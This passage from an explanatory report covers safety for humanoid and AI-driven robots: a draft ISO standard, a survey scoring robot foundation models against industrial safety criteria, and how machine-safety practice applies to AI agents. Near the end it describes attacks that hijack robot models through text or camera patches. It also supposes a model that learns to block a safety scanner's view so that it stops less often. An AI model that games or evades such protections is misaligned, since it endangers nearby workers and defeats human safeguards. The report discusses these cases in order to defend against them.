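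Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September, monitors its surroundings for people and moves out of the way, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Agility's technology chief calls this a "complex safe motion system" whose response depends on what kind of human presence it detects. A seated robot has less far to fall, so cutting its power may be acceptable again. But sitting down takes time and relies on the same joints and control software as standing still. The robot also detects people using vision-based sensors and what Agility calls proprietary AI algorithms, so a person it fails to detect gets none of these protections.

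ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover machines with actively controlled stability, which it defines as needing active control to stay balanced, with possible instability if the power fails. The project is still at an early stage, and ISO lists the text as a committee draft on which consultation has started. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British trade association MTA, invited comments on the proposal until 12 April 2025. According to DIN, a parallel European project began on 9 January 2026.

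The draft covers the robots themselves. ISO will develop a second part separately to cover their integration into a workplace, presumably including cells like the one at Siemens. Places open to the public are outside the scope. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports on a separate international standard, which is about how well legged robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles.

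### What the published models document about safety

Kube and colleagues, two of whom work at Siemens, assessed how close robot foundation models are to industrial use. They derived 149 criteria from 125 publications on industrial robotics and sorted them into eleven groups, such as safety and compliance, real-time performance, and cost. They then used GPT-5.1, a language model, to check the paper on each of 324 robot models against each criterion separately. They instructed it to mark a criterion as unmet unless the paper clearly supported it.

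Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 scored highest, meeting 18 of the 149 criteria (12%). Safety and compliance was the weakest group, with only 11 models (3.4%) meeting any of its criteria. For one criterion, real-time reactive safety, GPT-5.1 found relevant text in 81% of the papers but judged that only one model satisfied it.

Kube and colleagues checked the method by having an expert rate three of the papers. GPT-5.1 agreed with the expert on 97% of 447 decisions. But the expert accepted only 31 criteria as met, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed 93% of the time. The published error rates imply that GPT-5.1 wrongly accepted about eight criteria and missed seven. Kube and colleagues regard their scores as cautious lower bounds, but because the two kinds of error nearly balance, the totals could just as easily be slightly too high.

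Kube and colleagues also report that 22% of the 50 best models met a safety criterion, compared with 3.4% of the whole collection. Both percentages represent 11 models. The other three weakest groups show the same pattern, so they probably selected the best 50 separately for each group. If so, the percentages rise because the denominator is smaller, and they don't show whether generally better models are safer.

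A robot may be safe even if the model it uses scores low. There is little reason for a paper about grasping to describe the light curtain around the laboratory, and the model may not need to meet many safety criteria if a separate function provides the protection. But the survey gives buyers good reason not to expect safety evidence from the papers that introduce these models, so the company that builds the robot or the cell will have to produce it.

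Gemini Robotics 1.5 already divides the work between two models, one that reasons about the task and one that generates movements. Kube and colleagues expect industrial robots to need similar layers, with checking kept separate from generating movements. The division seems to have helped mainly with flexibility, as the system met only one safety criterion. A reasoning model may well prevent some foolish actions. To count it as a safety function, a developer would have to show how often it fails and whether it fails on the same scenes as the model it supervises. The studies of correlated errors described earlier give little reason to assume that the two models fail on different scenes.

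### Which demands carry over

Machine safety's practice of making specific claims is useful for AI agents even where the standards do not yet fit. An assessor can evaluate the claim that a robot arm will not strike anyone in a particular cell, because it specifies the hazard, the people and the place, but a general claim that an agent is safe is too vague to be much use. The claim that a robot will not hand over a corrosive liquid without a matching order is also specific enough to assess, and a device could be designed to check it.

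The requirement that safety functions be independent applies to AI agents almost unchanged. The function that stops the robot needs its own sensors, computer and power supply, and the agent must not be able to alter the function's settings. If one model both plans the robot's movements and detects people for the safety function, and it fails to detect someone, it can plan a path through the place where that person is standing without raising an alarm. Developers may be tempted to combine the two jobs because the model already receives the camera images and can describe what is in them.

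Reassessment after changes becomes more important because developers update models often. To show by testing alone that an agent picks the wrong bottle less than once in 10,000 deliveries, a manufacturer needs 30,000 correct deliveries in a row, which take 1,500 hours at 20 an hour. An update to the model makes that result obsolete. The evidence for the barcode reader and the laser scanner remains valid after the update, as long as the robot's speed, reach, braking and load stay within the assessed limits. This is probably the strongest practical argument for keeping the agent outside the safety function.

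The argument does not extend to a humanoid's balancing software, which is part of the stopping function. New walking software can change the stopping time, so the designer has to measure it again. The hazards also have to be reassessed when the robot is given new tasks, even if the software is unchanged. For example, a robot that has been carrying cardboard boxes presents different risks when it carries solvents.

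A failure budget can be applied to AI agents wherever people can count the occasions on which something might go wrong, as they can with deliveries. A budget for "harmful tasks" in general is much harder to set, because nobody knows how many there are or how often an agent will encounter one. The designer may be able to divide the problem into hazards with separate budgets, but any hazard left off the list will have no budget.

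### Where the comparison weakens

Machine safety starts from an intended use, but an agent is attractive because its user need not decide the use in advance. A risk assessment for a press covers one press doing known work, while a general-purpose robot could face thousands of tasks. A designer can reply that the collision limits are set without reference to the task. For the remaining hazards, a factory can restrict what the robot handles, which tools it picks up and which rooms it enters. This answer is convincing for a robot that moves crates in a warehouse, but it becomes weaker as the buyer asks for more variety, because each restriction removes some of the flexibility the buyer is paying for.

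The lack of an agreed safe state is a deeper problem. A robot that stops while pouring a chemical may let the container overflow, and one that stops while lowering a load leaves it hanging over the floor. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes more generally in *Physical AI Safety*, an article for Automation World, that stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes hazards and faults from cases in which somebody withdraws the robot's permission to act. If an operator cancels a job and the robot carries on slowly within its zone, a function that monitors only speed and distance would not stop it.

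Designers of process plants have long decided for every valve whether it should open or close when the power fails. Gill-Lakhowal notes that existing conventions, such as the ISA-88 standard for batch production, may already define how to leave an action safely, though engineers need to verify how much they cover. The recommended test is to withdraw permission at random moments, compare what the robot does with the approved plan, and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

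A developer could apply this to an agent by composing its tasks from a library of actions such as gripping, carrying and pouring, each with its own way to reach a safe state. For pouring, that might mean tilting the bottle back, and for lifting, setting the load down. But a model that generates joint movements directly has no such library, so something outside the model would have to detect which action is under way. If the agent also has to bring about the safe state itself, its errors can compromise that state as well as the task.

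The remaining doubt is that failure budgets are based on the assumption that nobody causes failures on purpose. That is reasonable for a relay that welds shut, but people can deliberately provoke errors in an AI agent. Kube and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers used text, or a disruptive patch in the camera's view, to badly degrade a robot model's performance or even take complete control of it. An attacker who finds a pattern that works can use it repeatedly, so the average error rate in ordinary operation does not put an upper limit on the risk.

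Training can also favour harmful behaviour without an attacker. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks quickly, each protective stop reduces its reward. The model might learn to leave a pallet where it blocks the scanner's view of approaching people, because the arm then stops less often. A designer could not treat this behaviour as an independent random fault, because it would occur specifically where it defeats the protection.

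Keeping the safety function separate from the agent addresses much of this problem. A text instruction that takes over the agent has no effect on a laser scanner that processes no text and accepts no commands from the agent. The separation distance already allows for an arm moving straight toward the person, whether the movement is accidental or deliberate. The designer can mount the scanner out of the robot's reach and have the arm stop when an object blocks the scanner's view, as DGUV recommends for overhead sensors. The scanner's settings also need protection from network attacks, which a PFH does not cover.

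This reply depends on the safety function being simple. If the protective stop relies on a neural person detector, a patch on a worker's jacket might hide the worker from both the detector and the agent. The reply is also weaker for hazards that no simple sensor can measure. For example, an attacker who persuades an agent to mix two cleaning products does not need to defeat the scanner, because the robot can do the job at a permitted speed with nobody nearby.
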